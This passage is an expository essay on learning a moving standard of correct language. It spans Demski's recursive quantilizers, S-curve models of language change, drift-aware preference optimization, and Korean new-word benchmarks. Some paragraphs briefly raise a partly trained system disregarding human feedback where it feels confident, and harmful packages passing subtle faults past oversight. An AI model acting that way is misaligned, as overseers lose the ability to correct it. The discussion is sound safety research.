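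The same arithmetic limits the risk of something worse. Let c be the probability that a random draw from S is disastrous, and q the fraction of S from which the quantilizer chooses. The risk is then at most c/q. If one of the ten sentences is a grave insult, c is 0.1 and q is 0.2, so the risk is at most 0.5, and it reaches that figure if the scorer wrongly ranks the insult in the top two. Choosing from the top five would lower the limit to 0.2 but let in weaker sentences. (A usable S would have to be much safer than this one.)

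The recursive version also learns V, S and p. Demski bundles them with an output, such as a sentence, into a single package. The procedure is:

1. Draw three packages at random from a starting distribution.
2. Take V from the first, S from the second and p from the third. Here V scores whole packages, and S is a distribution over packages.
3. Quantilize, which produces a new package.
4. Repeat with new packages in place of the old ones, and at the end read the sentence out of the resulting package.

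After enough rounds, the distribution of packages may stop changing. Three packages drawn from this stationary distribution then produce new packages with the same distribution. Similarly, shuffling a well-shuffled pack of cards again leaves every order as likely as before.

Joel Saarinen, a later reader, describes this equilibrium as the level at which further justification makes no meaningful difference. Demski takes a slightly different view in the comments under *Normativity* (2020), a companion essay. He would stop teaching the system after a certain amount of learning, rather than at a certain level, once its uncertainty about what people want is close enough to people's own.

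Many stationary distributions exist, and plenty would be useless or harmful. People steer towards a good one through the choice of starting distribution. If the system produces a bad sentence, people can object, which lowers the probability of every starting distribution that tends to lead to that sentence. They can object in the same way to a scoring rule or to a method of choosing scoring rules. This would take an enormous amount of computation, because the only known way to test a starting distribution is to run the whole procedure from it many times.

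Demski concedes two failures, one of which is that the system cannot reinterpret feedback. Somebody has to translate each comment into a change in the probabilities of the starting distributions, and that translation is permanent. If a teacher marked "Somebody left their umbrella" wrong, the system keeps counting the mark against packages that write such sentences, even after its packages have learned that the teacher was enforcing a style rule.

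The other failure is that feedback only partly corrects the starting distribution. Harmful packages there could select innocent-looking successors with subtle faults and then disappear from later rounds, so feedback on the final packages would miss them. People could remove harmful packages from the starting distribution one at a time, but because no earlier round selected those packages, the system would have no basis for learning a general lesson.

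### What the later posts changed

In *Recursive Quantilizers II* (December 2020), Demski tries to repair both failures. People supply an initial scoring rule that takes their feedback literally. The packages that do well under it supply the scoring rules for the next round, which can use context and written comments to interpret what people meant. A mark against "their" therefore always affects the first round, but later rounds can treat it as a comment on newspaper style. Demski wants a system that can reinterpret anything people tell it but never ignore them altogether. The initial data also include examples of sound and unsound reasoning, so that packages learn to inspect one another.

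He admits that a practical version would put this balance at risk, because a partly trained system might start to disregard people exactly where it was confident they were mistaken.

In the same post, Demski explains why he had begun to doubt quantilizers. The limit c/q covers only one round. If c is 0.001 and q is 0.1, the risk is up to 1 per cent per round, so the limit over 100 rounds is 100 per cent, which rules nothing out. If the risk halved each round, the total would stay below 2 per cent. Demski suggests requiring such a reduction, but he had no argument that the rounds would deliver it. He also expects coherent but wrong sets of values to be common among random packages. If c is larger than q, c/q exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

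*Normativity* gives the philosophical case for the project. A description of what people choose or say they value doesn't settle what they should do, because they can question those choices and values. Demski wants a method of revising beliefs that is itself open to revision. A commenter, Bunthut, saw a tension here, since a system that can revise any of its beliefs still needs some fixed procedure for doing so. Demski compared the procedure to a computer's hardware, which stays the same but places few restrictions on the programs that run on it. That is a reasonable answer, though it means the method has very weak foundations rather than none.

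By early 2021 Demski was dissatisfied with his explanation of why the requirements belong together. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* derives them from four starting points and does not use quantilizers. One is the wish to recover from any human error, including errors in the system's design. Another is the lack of a rigorous theory of feedback on reasoning. Such a theory would need hypotheses that evaluate other hypotheses, and even themselves. Evidence against one would then shift belief in the others in ways that Bayes's rule does not obviously allow. Demski did not think this would take many years to solve, but he warned that easy solutions to the separate requirements might not work together.

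### Objections

Jérémy Perret, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman (2021), who reviewed the agenda as a trial of peer review for forum posts, object to its main example. They argue that language as a whole has no single correct usage. News organisations differ in how they want writers to treat facts, and genres of fiction differ in how much disbelief they ask readers to suspend. People who prescribe rules for language usually have a social or political aim. A system might surpass people at grammar, but to be a superhuman writer it would have to outperform them at many tasks with separate norms, rather than come closer to one ideal.

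Demski's argument still holds if each community has its own standard, as on Lewis's account, because the evidence about each standard remains unreliable. Perret and colleagues themselves accept that people can learn language as a skill without a gold standard. They go too far when they say that rules for correct usage do not exist, since no group of English speakers would accept "He sleep is quiet no". David Schlangen argues nearly the opposite in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, where he says that language rests on public, authoritative standards for doing things right. The objection does add to the learner's task, though, because the learner has to infer whose standard each piece of feedback is about.

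The reviewers also doubt that self-examination would free a system from its starting assumptions. Two systems with different starting points might examine themselves thoroughly and still disagree about the norms. Demski hopes that any good enough starting point would lead to much the same conclusions, but he has not shown this.

Rohin Shah, who summarised the agenda for the Alignment Newsletter, questioned whether people could give good feedback at the more abstract levels. He argued that people thinking abstractly often miss considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case. Most speakers can tell whether "I met them at work" sounds right, for example, but few could say how a learner should decide how much to trust dictionaries. In the discussion under *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski replied that the system must be able to accept feedback at every level but need not receive it.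 Shah asked what the ability was for if the feedback never came. Demski answered that advice about reasoning, such as how to handle probabilities, applies at every level at once. He added that a compact system would have to use the same machinery for many levels, so a correction to one would spread to the others.

Shah also thought a fairly simple way of interpreting feedback might be good enough. Researchers often assume that a person chooses option a with probability proportional to exp(β × U(a)), where U(a) is how good the option is and β is how reliably the person picks good ones. This "Boltzmann" model allows for mistakes, but it implies that the most common choice is the best one. Demski objected that using it would lead to badly wrong conclusions about what people value when most of them make the same mistake.

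Language is a poor test of that objection. If 60 per cent of writers adopt a new spelling, the model infers that the new spelling is better, and dictionaries may soon list it as the preferred spelling. But most people who first encounter the original Monty Hall problem choose not to switch, and their agreement doesn't make staying the better choice. The more a norm resembles this puzzle rather than spelling, the more Demski's objection matters.

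Shah replied that a crude training method can produce a model whose understanding is subtler than the method, so developers could use the Boltzmann assumption in training and still get a system that interprets instructions sensibly. Chatbots have since provided evidence for his view on everyday requests, since feedback training also uses people's choices between answers. Demski was more concerned that a system might turn out more capable than its makers expected, and that their tools might then fail to detect its faults. Shah preferred to keep checking whether a method still worked and to repair it when it didn't, and he doubted that anyone would find a single method for every level of capability.

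They also discussed whether the order of feedback should matter. Shah pointed out that an early mistake can become permanent if early feedback determines how the system interprets later feedback. But if order makes no difference, it is hard to see how the system's interpretation could improve. Demski proposed restarting training each time people add feedback. The system would first read all the feedback literally, then reread it under each improved interpretation. He meant this as an ideal to approximate, since constant retraining would be impractical.

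Treating old and new feedback equally makes sense if English doesn't change. If it does, a judgment from 2010 and one from 2026 can contradict each other and both be right. The learner then needs the date of each judgment and some estimate of how quickly judgments go out of date.

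## Mathematical models of a moving standard

Even when the date of every judgment is available, a learner still needs a rule for how much less weight to give old judgments than new ones. The right weighting depends on how fast the standard changes and how noisy the judgments are.

### Drift as a change in probability

A yes-or-no verdict such as f(x, c, t) can't represent disagreement among speakers. A more informative measure is P(correct | sentence), the probability that a randomly chosen member of the community accepts the sentence. A learner's evidence also depends on P(sentence), which is how often each sentence occurs.

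Machine-learning researchers call changes in such probabilities concept drift. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) separates two kinds. In real concept drift, P(y|x), the probability of label y for input x, changes while P(x) stays the same. In virtual drift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. A change in the standard of linguistic correctness is real drift, because it changes P(correct | sentence). For example, the share of speakers who accept "This is my friend Jay, I met them at work" might rise from 20 to 60 per cent over a decade. The sudden increase in sentences about lockdowns in 2020 was virtual drift, because most of them were correct by the existing standard.

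Researchers define drift differently. The review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) counts a change in either probability as drift, because both carry information about the learner's environment. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) requires the change to be unforeseeable, so hotter weather every summer is not drift. By that criterion, a spelling reform with a published start date would not be drift either. But a learner that ignored the reform would still misspell words, so it makes sense to count foreseen changes too.

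The two kinds of drift are hard to tell apart in practice. *Autoregressive based Drift Detection Method* (2022) acknowledges this and notes that detection algorithms only look for changes that affect a model's output. The problem is worse with text, because a base model is trained on sentences that aren't labeled correct or incorrect. If "them" for one named person becomes twice as common in newspapers, more writers may have accepted the construction, or journalists may be writing about more non-binary people.

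A partial remedy is to measure a new form's share of the times writers could have used either form. If newspapers report more oil spills, both "spilled" and "spilt" become more frequent, but the share of "spilled" may not change. This share is still only evidence of acceptance, since many people who write "spilt" also accept "spilled".

### How a new form spreads

Linguists have long thought that a new form's share follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. *A Probabilistic Approach in Historical Linguistics Word Order Change in Infinitival Clauses* (2020) quotes a statement of the idea from 1954. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

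p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here p is the new form's share, t₀ is the year in which it reaches 50 per cent, and r sets how fast the form spreads. The curve comes from assuming that people pick up the form from those who already use it. The share then grows at r × p × (1 − p) a year, because p measures how many people already use the form and 1 − p how many have yet to adopt it. Growth is fastest at the midpoint, where it equals r/4, and the rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes about 4.4/r years.

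Górski and Eder (2021), in *Modeling the dynamics of language change*, fitted such curves to nine changes in Polish between the fifteenth and eighteenth centuries, using 790 texts with about 12 million words. They measured each share in 20-year windows that overlapped by ten years. Most of the changes followed the curve closely, though some needed a more flexible version. In one change, "większy" replaced "więtszy" as the word for "bigger". The new form first appears in a text of 1543, and the old one had almost vanished by 1746, though it appears once more in 1825.

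Not every change has a slow start. *Extracting information from S-curves of language change* (Ghanbarnejad et al., 2014) uses the Bass model, in which the share p grows at the rate (a + b × p) × (1 − p). Here b measures how readily people copy one another, and a measures outside pressure, such as a ruling by a language academy. When a is zero, the model gives the logistic curve with r = b.

Their data came from Google's collection of digitised books. For the spelling of Russian names in English, where "Saratov" replaced "Saratow", they found a = 0 and b = 0.099 a year. For "spilled" replacing "spilt", a was 0.001 and b only 0.030. The German spelling reform of 1996, which replaced "ß" with "ss" after short vowels, showed the opposite pattern, with a = 0.229 and b = 0. At that rate, half of the remaining old spellings disappear every three years, starting at once, so even an official reform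 took years to spread through German print.

Neither formula explains why a new form wins. On Lewis's account of convention, people prefer to do what most others do, which puts a rare form at a disadvantage. *Complex networks and human language* points out that in the simplest diffusion model an innovation always spreads, however rare it is at the start. *Symmetry and Universality in Language Change* (2015) attributes the S-curve to some asymmetry that gives the new form a higher growth rate than the old one. The historical evidence is also selective. Górski and Eder took their nine changes from handbooks on the history of Polish, which record changes that happened. The good fits they found are therefore little help in predicting whether a form with a 2 per cent share today will replace its rival or die out.

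Other models include a tipping point. In the epidemic-style model of *Diversity, competition, extinction* (2010), a word keeps a stable population of users only if people pass it on above a certain rate. Ghanbarnejad and colleagues also simulated people who adopt a form immediately when enough of their contacts have, and otherwise only occasionally. In an extreme case, everyone talks to everyone, and each person switches only when 30 per cent of the others have. A form with a 25 per cent share then stays there indefinitely. If some event lifts it to 31 per cent, everybody switches, and a learner could not have predicted this from earlier usage.

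### What a corpus shows of a change in progress

Suppose that a new form follows a logistic curve with r = 0.5 a year and has a 50 per cent share today. A developer collects a corpus spread evenly over the last 20 years. With today as t = 0, the form's average share in the corpus is

(1/20) × ∫ from −20 to 0 of 1/(1 + e^(−0.5t)) dt = (1/10) × [ln 2 − ln(1 + e^(−10))] ≈ 0.07

A base model gets its lowest penalty by matching the corpus, so if it ignores dates, it will give the new form a probability of about 7 per cent, although half of today's speakers would use it. Restricting the corpus to the last five years raises that probability only to about 25 per cent. Two years from now, the share of speakers who use the new form will be 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73 per cent.

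This is a fast change by historical standards. The same calculation for the two slower rates that Ghanbarnejad and colleagues measured gives much smaller errors:

| Rate a year | Time from 10% to 90% | Share today | Share in a 20-year corpus | Share in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the example) | 9 years | 50% | 7% | 73% |
| 0.099 ("Saratov") | 44 years | 50% | 28% | 55% |
| 0.030 ("spilled") | 146 years | 50% | 43% | 51% |

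Published text adds a further delay. In *From sunblock to softblock*, Ryskina, Gormley and colleagues (2026) compared new words in print and on Twitter. They note that publishers adopt innovations less readily than individuals do, so a word is probably already in wide use by the time it gets into print. If print ran three years behind speech in the example, the corpus share would fall from 7 to 2 per cent.

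If the texts in the same corpus are dated, they can also be used to forecast usage. The logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), rises in a straight line when p follows a logistic curve. In the example it was −2.5 five years ago, when the share was about 8 per cent, and it is 0 today. Extending the line by two years gives 1, which corresponds to 73 per cent. But the forecast holds only if the change continues, and changes can be reversed, as the *Chicago Manual*'s first approval of singular "they" was.

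A change is also easier to date afterwards than to notice as it begins. Ryskina and colleagues date a word's rise on Twitter to the first year in which its cumulative uses exceed 1/300 of its total uses in their corpus. In the example, this rule dates the rise to about 12 years ago, when the share was 0.2 per cent. Nobody could have applied the rule then, because the total includes later uses.

### The lag of a moving average

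A learner can also follow a standard without forecasting it. Let S(t) be the share of speakers who accept a form at step t, and M(t) the learner's estimate of that share. At each step the learner receives a judgment Y(t), which equals S(t) plus a random error e(t) with standard deviation σ. It then moves its estimate part of the way towards the judgment:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ) M(t) + λ Y(t)

An exponential moving average with a learning rate λ between 0 and 1 multiplies the weight of each past judgment by 1 − λ at every step. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a mathematical study from Google DeepMind, uses the same rule for an assistant that learns its user's values, though this assistant also influences the user.

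Now let the standard rise by v at every step, and let G(t) = S(t) − M(t) be the gap. Subtracting the learner's equation from S(t+1) = S(t) + v gives

G(t+1) = (1 − λ) G(t) + v − λ e(t)

The errors average out to zero, so the average gap settles where G = (1 − λ)G + v, which gives G = v/λ. This is the lag. The gap also fluctuates because of the errors. If they are independent from one step to the next, its variance V settles where V = (1 − λ)²V + λ²σ², which gives V = σ²λ/(2 − λ). A higher λ shortens the lag and makes the estimate noisier. The average squared error combines both:

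v²/λ² + σ²λ/(2 − λ)

If a step is a month, v = 0.01 and σ = 0.2 fit the corpus example near its midpoint, where the share grows by 12.5 percentage points a year, or about 0.01 a month. The value of σ corresponds to a learner who asks six people a month, because the average of six yes-or-no verdicts has a standard deviation of 0.5/√6, or about 0.2, when opinion is evenly split.

| λ | Lag | Standard deviation from noise | Typical total error |
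|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives λ³/(2 − λ)² = v²/σ² = 0.0025, so the best λ is about 0.20. A common approximation replaces 2 − λ with 2, which gives λ = (4v²/σ²)^(1/3), or about 0.22, and the error at that value is almost the same. By this formula, if the standard moved eight times more slowly, the best λ would be about a quarter as large.

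This analysis assumes new judgments every month. If the judgments stop, the estimate stops changing while the standard keeps moving, and the gap grows by v a month, or 12 percentage points in a year. A base model is in this position after its training cutoff. The variance formula also covers only independent errors, and no choice of λ removes a mistake that all six people share.

### Windows, change points and regret

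A simpler scheme, the sliding window, averages the last w judgments equally and ignores the rest. Its lag is v(w + 1)/2 and its variance is σ²/w, so a window of nine months gives the same lag and noise as a moving average with λ = 0.2. Nine months after a sudden jump, however, the window contains no old judgments, while the moving average has closed only 87 per cent of the gap. But a window also discards old judgments that may still be good, and it works badly if judgments arrive so irregularly that some windows are nearly empty.

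Change-point detection suits standards that stay the same for long periods and then jump. The learner averages all its judgments until recent ones differ from earlier ones by more than noise would explain, then discards the earlier ones and starts a new average. If acceptance of a form jumps from 20 to 80 per cent, the change of 0.6 stands out clearly within three months, because the average of three months' judgments has a standard deviation of about 0.12. Steady drift of 0.01 a month moves the standard by only 0.03 in that time, which is too little to stand out. A detector set to react to any difference above two standard deviations would also raise a false alarm about every two years, and the learner would discard sound evidence each time. The method needs new judgments soon after the jump, and it can't show whether a real change in the norm caused the difference.

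Theorists compare such methods by their regret, which is the total reward a learner loses by not making the best choices. Ordinary regret measures the learner against the best single choice for the whole period. This is a poor yardstick when the standard moves. If "spilt" is right for the first half of a period and "spilled" for the second, the best fixed choice is wrong half the time. Dynamic regret compares the learner with the best choice at each step instead:

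dynamic regret = Σₜ [reward of the best choice at step t − reward of the learner's choice at step t]

No method does well against a standard that can move anywhere at any moment, so theorists assume a limit on its total movement. They describe the standard at step t with a set of numbers, θₜ. The variation budget B is an upper limit on the sum of the distances between consecutive values of θₜ. The movement within that limit can be gradual or sudden. Moving 0.01 a month for 100 months requires a budget of about 1, and a single jump of 0.6 requires 0.6.

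Theorists hope for "sublinear" dynamic regret, which grows more slowly than the number of steps, so that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. This generally requires the budget to grow more slowly than time, but the budget of a language that keeps changing at a steady pace grows in proportion to time. The moving-average learner can then achieve at best a small, stable lag behind a living language, and its typical error stays at 0.08 however long it runs.

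### Preference optimization with dated judgments

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is feedback training without a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on raters' choices, making preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less probable relative to a reference model, usually a copy from before this stage of training. DPO assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which is the Boltzmann model that Shah defended, applied to two options. If the answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, a rater prefers the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))).

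That formula does not include the date of a judgment. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO both assume stable preferences. When a judgment from 2010 contradicts one from 2026, DPO treats the disagreement as rater error.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, let the rewards depend on time. This fits the S-curve, because if r₁ − r₂ grows by 0.5 a year, the share of raters who prefer the first answer follows a logistic curve with a rate of 0.5. Their method, non-stationary DPO, multiplies the penalty for a judgment made at step t by γ^(T − t − 1), where T is the present and γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95 and 100 past steps, the newest judgments have a weight of 1, those about 14 steps older have a weight of about 0.5, and the oldest have a weight below 0.01. The weights decline at the same rate as in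 a moving average with λ = 1 − γ.

The theory sets γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), where d is the number of parameters that describe the preferences, so faster drift requires faster fading. It assumes that the variation budget B is known and that every past time step contributed some judgments. Few real collections of feedback would meet either condition. With n judgments, the bound on the final loss is proportional to √B/n^(1/4). If B is fixed, halving the bound takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for standard methods that assume no drift. The bound does not shrink if B grows as fast as √n.

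Son and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2, an older open model with 7 billion parameters. In one test, the preferred answers to questions about global issues shifted gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. Non-stationary DPO predicted more than 60 per cent of the current preferences, against about 55 per cent for methods that ignore dates. Adding the date to the prompt with ordinary DPO made no meaningful difference. In other tests, the preferences switched suddenly from those of one reward model to those of another. Non-stationary DPO's advantage reached 20 percentage points when the switch was recent and affected most of the data. When preferences did not drift, non-stationary and ordinary DPO did equally well.

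These results show that fading helps when preferences change, but Son and colleagues built the change into the data rather than observing people change their minds. For one set of tests, they also chose γ using the known date of the switch, which a developer facing unannounced drift could not do. In a smaller simulation, though, any γ from 0.5 to 0.9 gave about the same final accuracy, so the exact value may not matter much.

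Later methods make different assumptions about where fresh judgments come from:

- EvoDPO, described in *ATLAS* (2026), also updates the reference model. Otherwise training keeps pulling the language model back towards an old standard. The accompanying proof shows that regular updates can give sublinear dynamic regret under drift, whereas a fixed reference can build up error in proportion to time. It assumes a simplified setting with new feedback in every round, and omits the check that accepts or rejects each new reference in the actual system.
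- *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) weights preference data by time as well, but its clock counts the turns of a conversation. It deals with a user who changes their request halfway through, and does not need new judgments about the wider community.
- SDPO, in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), learns from the conversations users are already having. When a user's preference reversed, the model unlearned the old one after a small number of interactions, and it kept earlier preferences that were compatible with the new one. This depends on users continuing to talk to the system and revealing what they want.

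Another approach keeps the reward model's parameters fixed. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) have the model infer a new person's preferences from a few of that person's recent choices. They prove that choices alone can leave a bias even with unlimited examples, and that adding the time each choice took can remove it, since people decide faster when they strongly prefer one answer. The proof of the bias covers a network with one linear layer, so it may not hold for larger models. The method still needs a few fresh judgments when it is used.

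Adapting quickly can also make a model forget what it learned earlier. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, describes training objectives that reward current preferences while penalising departures from the model's earlier behaviour. The penalty works much like a low λ, protecting the model against a bad batch of feedback but slowing its adaptation when the community's standard has really changed.

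### Is language too irregular to model?

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith would regard these equations as far too simple. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that human intelligence belongs to a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and that mathematics cannot model this system well enough for a computer to match human intelligence.

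Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, had already applied the argument to conversation. They said that human dialogue does not meet the conditions for any known type of mathematical model, that it is too varied for anyone to collect enough data, and that much of what speakers mean never appears in their words. They concluded that no machine could master dialogue in its full generality. Chatbots now hold open-ended conversations every day, which at least shows that the obstacles were smaller than the paper suggested.

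Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the case in terms of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all the histories it could have had. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Players' average wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, but the typical player loses about 5 per cent. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human behaviour is also non-ergodic, so the data a model is used on never come from the same distribution as its training data, and a low training error does not guarantee a low error on future data.

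Landgrebe and Smith are right about the guarantee, and the corpus example illustrates their point, since the 20-year average was 7 per cent and today's share is 50 per cent. But a mismatch can be small, as with "spilled", where the two figures were 43 and 50 per cent. They also accept that language models are computable partial models of mostly correct syntax, which is a large part of correct English.

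A learner can also follow recent samples without making long-range predictions. The derivation of the lag did not depend on why English changes. Even if the standard moves unpredictably in either direction, the average gap still ends up no larger than v/λ, as long as the standard never moves by more than v in a step and the learner keeps receiving fresh judgments.

In a review of the book, Simon (2023) argues that people cope with hurricanes and stock markets, to the extent that they do, by using limited and often flawed approximations, including computer models. If these are good enough for people, Simon sees little reason why a machine would need a perfect model. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* also argues that perfect models may be unnecessary, and that Landgrebe and Smith have shown only a practical impossibility with current mathematical techniques.

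Still, a moving average of verdicts on a construction can't be computed until people have judged it, and speakers keep producing words that nobody has judged. Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail on sequences that are absent from their training material. This is too pessimistic about syntax, because language models write grammatical sentences that no one has written before. New words support their view better. Before "baecation", a holiday with a romantic partner, caught on among Twitter users, a model could perhaps have guessed its meaning from its parts, but it could not have learned from old text whether English speakers would adopt the word.

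## How well language models keep up with changing usage

Understanding a new form, judging whether it is correct and using it unprompted are separate abilities, so a model that can work out what "baecation" means may still never write the word. With "This is my friend Jay, I met them at work", a model understands the pronoun if it takes "them" to mean Jay instead of a group. It judges the sentence well if it accurately estimates the share of speakers who accept it. It uses the form unprompted if it writes "them" for Jay when the earlier text has not.

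People can also have one of these abilities without the others. A copy editor who struck out "Everyone raised their hands" before 2017 still understood the sentence. Researchers have mostly tested models on understanding, probably because checking whether a definition is right is much easier than measuring what share of speakers accept a form.

### Why the newest words are the hardest

A base model has few chances to learn a word coined in the last year before its training cutoff. The word has had only months to appear in print, and it is usually still at the slow start of its S-curve. Most of the dictionary entries and articles that explain it come later. The problem is milder for forms in the middle of their spread, as in the earlier corpus example.

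Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) estimated how little evidence of new words models get from text. For *KoAGE*, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) for new Korean words, they counted how many documents in a collection of 12.8 million contained each word before a model's cutoff. The median was six documents for words up to a year old, seven for words two to four years old and 14 for older ones. Models defined more of the words that appeared in more documents. But among words that appeared in the same number of documents, models did better on older ones, by about 3.5 percentage points for each extra year. The collection is not any model's training data, so these counts only roughly indicate how often each word appeared in that data.

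### New words in Korean

To find new words, Kim and colleagues wrote programs that extracted 3.9 million candidate forms from newspapers, chat messages, video comments and other sources. Most were names, typing errors or old words. The programs ranked the candidates by how closely they resembled new words that lexicographers had already catalogued. A language model then judged the top 2,000 based on dated examples of their use. The final collection has 4,271 entries, including words from web searches and from the lexicographers' lists. A Korean-language expert checked a sample of the automatically collected words and agreed with about 95 per cent of the decisions.

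Testers also need a date for each word, to tell whether it appeared before or after a model's cutoff. Kim and colleagues took the year from a dated reference work where they could. Otherwise they used the earliest occurrence with the right meaning in their collection or in the top 200 search results. Their dates were within a year of the lexicographers' dates for 90 per cent of the words they could check. People may have used a word before its earliest known appearance, so a few "later" words could have been in the training data. The main result hardly changed when Kim and colleagues counted only words first seen at least a year after the cutoff, so this does not seem to have affected it much.

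The study tested 21 models with cutoffs from 2021 to 2026. Thirteen were proprietary models, which companies offer only as a service, and eight were open-weight models, which anyone can download. Three tasks concerned existing words: defining a word, choosing the right word for a gap in a sentence, and identifying how a word was formed, such as by joining two whole words or abbreviating a phrase. In the definition task, models could answer "don't know", and a model from a different company graded the answers. A human rater checked a sample of the grades and agreed with 81 per cent of them.

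| Average correct | Proprietary, words before cutoff | Proprietary, words after cutoff | Open-weight, words before cutoff | Open-weight, words after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition, from the word alone | 34.7% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 1.1% |
| Definition, with one example sentence | 51.7% | 31.2% | 31.4% | 15.3% |
| Gap in a sentence, four options | 91.1% | 83.3% | 76.5% | 59.8% |
| Formation, from the word alone | 53.9% | 48.5% | 26.5% | 27.1% |
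| Formation, with a definition | 57.2% | 59.3% | 25.1% | 31.1% |

Even the 11.1 per cent probably overstates what the proprietary models had learned about later words, since a reader can sometimes guess a word's meaning from its parts. These models defined 19.5 per cent of the later words whose form makes their meaning clear, but only 1.9 per cent of the most opaque ones. The Korean word "gapbunssa", which means a sudden awkward silence, keeps only one syllable from each of three words, so a newcomer would struggle to guess its meaning.

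Words from just before the cutoff were nearly as hard. In a year-by-year comparison, five models each defined only 13 to 30 per cent of the words from their own cutoff year. Some models outside this comparison did worse, including Solar Pro 4, from the Korean company Upstage, which defined 1.1 per cent. A model with a stated cutoff of February 2026 may therefore not know the vocabulary of early 2026.

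Models score much higher on filling gaps. Proprietary models chose correctly 86 per cent of the time even for words they could not define, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. But a model can get this far by eliminating options that don't fit, so the result depends on the wrong options. In *KoAGE* these were a new word formed in the same way, a candidate that the collection process had rejected, and a near-synonym that clashed with the sentence. The newest models were also tested on very few later words in this task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol got a perfect score, but on only 22 sentences.

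A similar task in another Korean benchmark, *KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), proved much harder. It used 1,785 words that lexicographers had selected from online news of 2020 to 2024. The best of nine models, GPT-5.4, filled 66 per cent of the gaps correctly, whereas the smaller GPT-5.4 mini had scored 78 per cent on later words in *KoAGE* and 90 per cent on earlier ones. Many of the wrong options in *KoNeoBench* had been chosen for being close to the right word in meaning or form, and most of the models' errors were choices of this kind. The models usually picked the right sort of word even when they missed the exact one.

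The models had even more trouble identifying the source words of blends and abbreviations such as "danmato", which combines "dalda" (to be sweet) with "tomato". GPT-5.4 scored 50 out of 100 on this task, and no other model did better. On a subset of the questions, linguistics students beat GPT-5.4 at this task and at filling gaps. GPT-5.4 was better than the human group as a whole at assigning technical terms to specialised fields.

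Lee and colleagues did not separate words by each model's training cutoff, but most of the models they tested came out after most of the words appeared. They suggest that the scores are low partly because the words are rare. If so, a later cutoff alone will not fix the problem, because many new words never become common.

Slang is even harder for language models. *KoNeoBench* draws only on news, where informal words tend to appear late or not at all. Kim and colleagues included such words and found that proprietary models defined 27 per cent of colloquial words, against 37 per cent of institutional ones such as the names of policies. About half the colloquial words are blends and abbreviations, while two-thirds of the institutional ones are strings of whole nouns. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from how people form slang. An example sentence helped more with colloquial words than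 with institutional ones.

Earlier tests in English also examined how models handle new words. NEO-BENCH (2024) tested models on 2,505 new words through tasks that included translation, and SLANG (2024) tested whether models could infer the meaning of Urban Dictionary entries newer than the models' cutoffs. Unlike *KoAGE*, neither compared each model's results on words from before and after its own cutoff, so neither could distinguish remembering a word from working out its meaning.

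### Using new forms without a prompt

Kim and colleagues also tested whether models could coin words. In one task, they chose words coined by Korean speakers that a model could not define, gave the model the parts of each word, and asked it to build a new word from them. Proprietary models produced the actual word 37 per cent of the time. More often, a model joined the parts by the same method as the speakers but shortened or ordered them differently.

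In the other task, four copies of a model played members of an online community where a real word had arisen, such as sellers of Buddhist-style goods. They chatted through 12 episodes without being told to coin a word. When Kim and colleagues gave them neither a detailed social setting nor any mention of word formation, the copies agreed on a name for the new thing in only 8 to 24 per cent of sessions. With both, the rate rose to between 88 and 94 per cent in tests on three models. The copies' names were abbreviations twice as often as the human coinages were.

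This simulation covers only 25 words, and the sentence about word formation influenced the kinds of words the models made. Still, it suggests that recent models can coin and share new words but seldom do so unless the prompt points them towards it.

The gap between understanding and use is easier to see with pronouns, because the same pronoun can be right or wrong depending on whom it refers to. Hartmann had 73 people and more than 40 combinations of model and prompt classify 174 uses of "they" from Reddit, written between 2013 and 2022, as plural, generic singular or specific singular. Hartmann chose women aged 20 to 27 as the human participants because young women tend to lead changes in language and are more likely to use singular "they".

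The best model, Kimi K3 with web search, got 94.5 per cent right. One student got 95.7 per cent, and no model matched her on the items she had judged. The other 72 people all scored lower than Kimi K3, as did a majority vote of the participants selected for their knowledge of English (86.2 per cent). Kimi K3 made no mistakes on plural "they" but did significantly worse on the specific singular, though still no worse than the average of the better human participants. This is a large improvement on Hartmann's first attempt in 2022, when GPT-3 could not do the task reliably.

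Hartmann's instructions classified "everyone" and "nobody" as plural, but many participants marked them as generic, which counted as an error. The models tended to follow the instructions. Hartmann later decided that the participants had a point and revised the classification, so the models had earned part of their original scores by following a questionable rule. Accepting the participants' answers on the three affected sentences would have raised the better group's average only from 78.5 to 79.7 per cent.

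All these comments are years older than the leading models, so the experiment does not test whether a model can follow a change that happens after its training cutoff. Hartmann also did not ask whether each use was acceptable, or whether a model would choose "they" itself.

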